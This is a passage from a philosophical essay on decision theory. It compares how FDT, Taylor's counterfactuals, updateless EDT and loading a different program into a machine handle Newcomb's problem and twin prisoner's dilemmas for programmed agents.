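Taylor prefers to say that if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would never have read that its code was A. This makes the source code depend on the robot's whole policy, including what it does after reading the code. In Newcomb's problem, this favours taking one box if the predictor reads the agent's code, since the predictor would have read B instead of A. In the twin case, if the same programmers copied one file into both robots, both would have contained B, which favours cooperating.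 If another team wrote the twin's code separately, the supposition gives no reason to think that the twin's code would have been different.

Taylor accepts that supposing different code means supposing a different past. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something earlier would have led them to. A commenter warned that this could lead a robot to choose badly. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite that experience. The most plausible world with such code might be one where going right usually yields 100. The robot would then go right in the actual world and get 5 instead of 10.

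Taylor replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a reward-maximising program would go right. A robot that did go right should conclude that it wasn't running such a program. The reply is fair as a comparison with FDT, but it doesn't show that the robot will choose well. Taylor expects the approach to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat the sort of agent something is as a consequence of what it does.

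One could keep the imagined world closer to the actual one by supposing that the code is A′, which is the same as A except that it returns Y in this situation. This is a small change to the program, and it is possible to make. But Taylor warns that some problems could punish agents for having special cases in their code. The payoff of A′ would then depend partly on the edit to the program as well as on the action it returned.

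Taylor's other alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is a fact about what would have happened. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows if it takes X and what follows if it takes Y. Proof-based UDT works essentially this way, so nonrealism also favours one-boxing, and it favours cooperation when the agent can prove that the other program's output matches her own, even if someone built that program independently. It has the same weakness, since an onlooker who knows that the robot takes X can derive anything from its taking Y. Taylor used to hold this view but came to think that it made judging another agent's choices too hard.

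The agent could also use probabilities instead of proofs and ask what she would expect if she learned that she follows a certain rule. MacDermott and colleagues call this updateless EDT. It takes one box and cooperates with the twin, and they think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that FDT's supporters can't accept the substitute. If the predictor only checks for a gene that two-boxers tend to have, learning that one's rule takes one box is still evidence that one lacks the gene, so updateless EDT takes one box where FDT is supposed to take both. Counting only what the agent learns about other algorithms doesn't fix the problem, because an algorithm could check people for the smoking lesion and damage the health of those who have it, and refraining from smoking would then be evidence that one has escaped the damage.

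A more speculative proposal, *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, keeps FDT's impossible supposition and tries to use the contradictions that follow from it. Anything is provable in a world where FDT recommends something it doesn't actually recommend, so an agent who could detect and discard such worlds would be left with FDT's actual recommendation. But FDT is supposed to arrive at its recommendation by comparing the payoffs of different outputs, which it can't do if the worlds with the other outputs have been discarded.

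### Loading another program

Causal abstraction can support a supposition about which program a machine runs. A stored program is a pattern of bits, and an engineer can overwrite it just as she can overwrite the register. Take a simple model of Newcomb's problem with a scanning predictor:

```
Program    := d
Prediction := the output of Program, as scanned on Monday
Box        := 1,000,000 if Prediction = "one box", otherwise 0
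Act        := the output of Program
```

The intervention do(Program = f) corresponds in hardware to writing the bits of f into the agent's memory before Monday and keeping them there. Every value of Program corresponds to something the memory can hold, which was not true of a variable for the product of 678 and 987. Loading f also leaves d's value unchanged.

FDT′ and the physical reading of the decision-rule variable fit this model directly. Schwarz's and Kocurek's suppositions fit it when being a certain kind of agent means running a certain program. Nobody can load a program into a human brain, but a person could have had different dispositions. Only part of Taylor's preferred alternative fits. An engineer can find out what a robot containing B would do, but intervening on a variable doesn't change its causes, so she can't learn this way why programmers would have written B. Nonrealism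 and updateless EDT fall outside the model because they are about what an agent can prove or infer, not about changing anything.

The advice depends on which programs the agent supposes different, and from when:

| What the agent supposes | Newcomb's problem, scanning predictor | Twin copied from the same file | Twin built independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own program is different, starting after the scan | Two boxes | Defect | Defect |
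| Her own program was different before the scan | One box | Defect | Defect |
| The file her program came from was different | One box | Cooperate | Defect |
| Every machine that runs d ran the same other program | One box | Cooperate | Cooperate |

An engineer could make any of these changes. The third shows that a possible supposition can lead twins with a common origin to cooperate. But the file is a cause of the agent's program, and an agent who supposes a change to the causes of her own dispositions again needs a reason not to suppose a change to the lesion.

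### Adding every similar agent

Only the last row gives FDT's advice for an independently built twin. FDT's supporters want the theory to cover such twins. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that separately develop and adopt the same decision theory. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, everything that instantiates a function changes together in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines. If each twin supposes only that her own program is different, both defect.

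The agent can restore cooperation by supposing that every machine running d runs f instead. This is possible, and unlike overwriting the twins' outputs at the last moment, it can also change the deliberation that leads to them.

Sometimes an agent has an ordinary reason to suppose that all the copies change. A commenter on Schwarz's post describes an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that follows the majority. If the other two agree, nothing one autopilot does can affect the plane, so comparing the effects of its own commands can't help it choose between left and right. Schwarz suggests treating such a system as part of a larger agent and improving the larger agent. The manufacturer does this by choosing one program and loading it into all three autopilots.

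Independent twins have no common manufacturer. If two species both arrive at d, they could both have arrived at f instead by separately making the same mistake, but the agent has no reason to suppose such a coincidence. If they both arrived at d because it is the correct answer to a mathematical question about how to choose, the natural way for both to have arrived at f is for f to have been the correct answer. If the answer is mathematically necessary, supposing that f was correct is another counterpossible.

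The agent must also decide who counts as similar. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether changing one person's algorithm would change their brother's, or changing one version of a language model would change the next. Pragmatic FDT would settle this by testing. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* allows programs with quite different code to match, such as two chess engines that always pick the same move. The match can also be partial, since two negotiators might respond alike to a low offer but have nothing else in common.

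These tests can show that the twin's program gives the same outputs as d, but not that it would give the same outputs as f if the agent were running f. If only her program changed, the two programs would no longer match. The twins change together only because the theory stipulates that her choice also sets the other machine's function.

Extending the supposition to similar agents also brings back some of FDT's less attractive advice. In Schwarz's example, a person is choosing whether to have children. If they suppose only that they themselves are the kind of agent who has none, their father's choice stays the same, and they can safely decide against having children. If they suppose this of every similar agent, their father has no children either, so they would never have been born, and FDT's advice to have children returns. A rule that includes the twin but not the father would need a further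 reason to treat them differently.

Even changing every machine that runs d doesn't change everything that FDT's counterfactual is meant to change. A predictor who relies on a proof that d returns "one box" still has a valid proof, so she still fills the opaque box, just as she does when somebody overwrites every output.

The agent could also suppose that the predictor's proof checker malfunctions and rejects the proof. Such a malfunction is possible, and supposing it gives the same advice as FDT. But her only reason to suppose it is that the checker should reject the proof if d returned "two boxes", which d cannot do.
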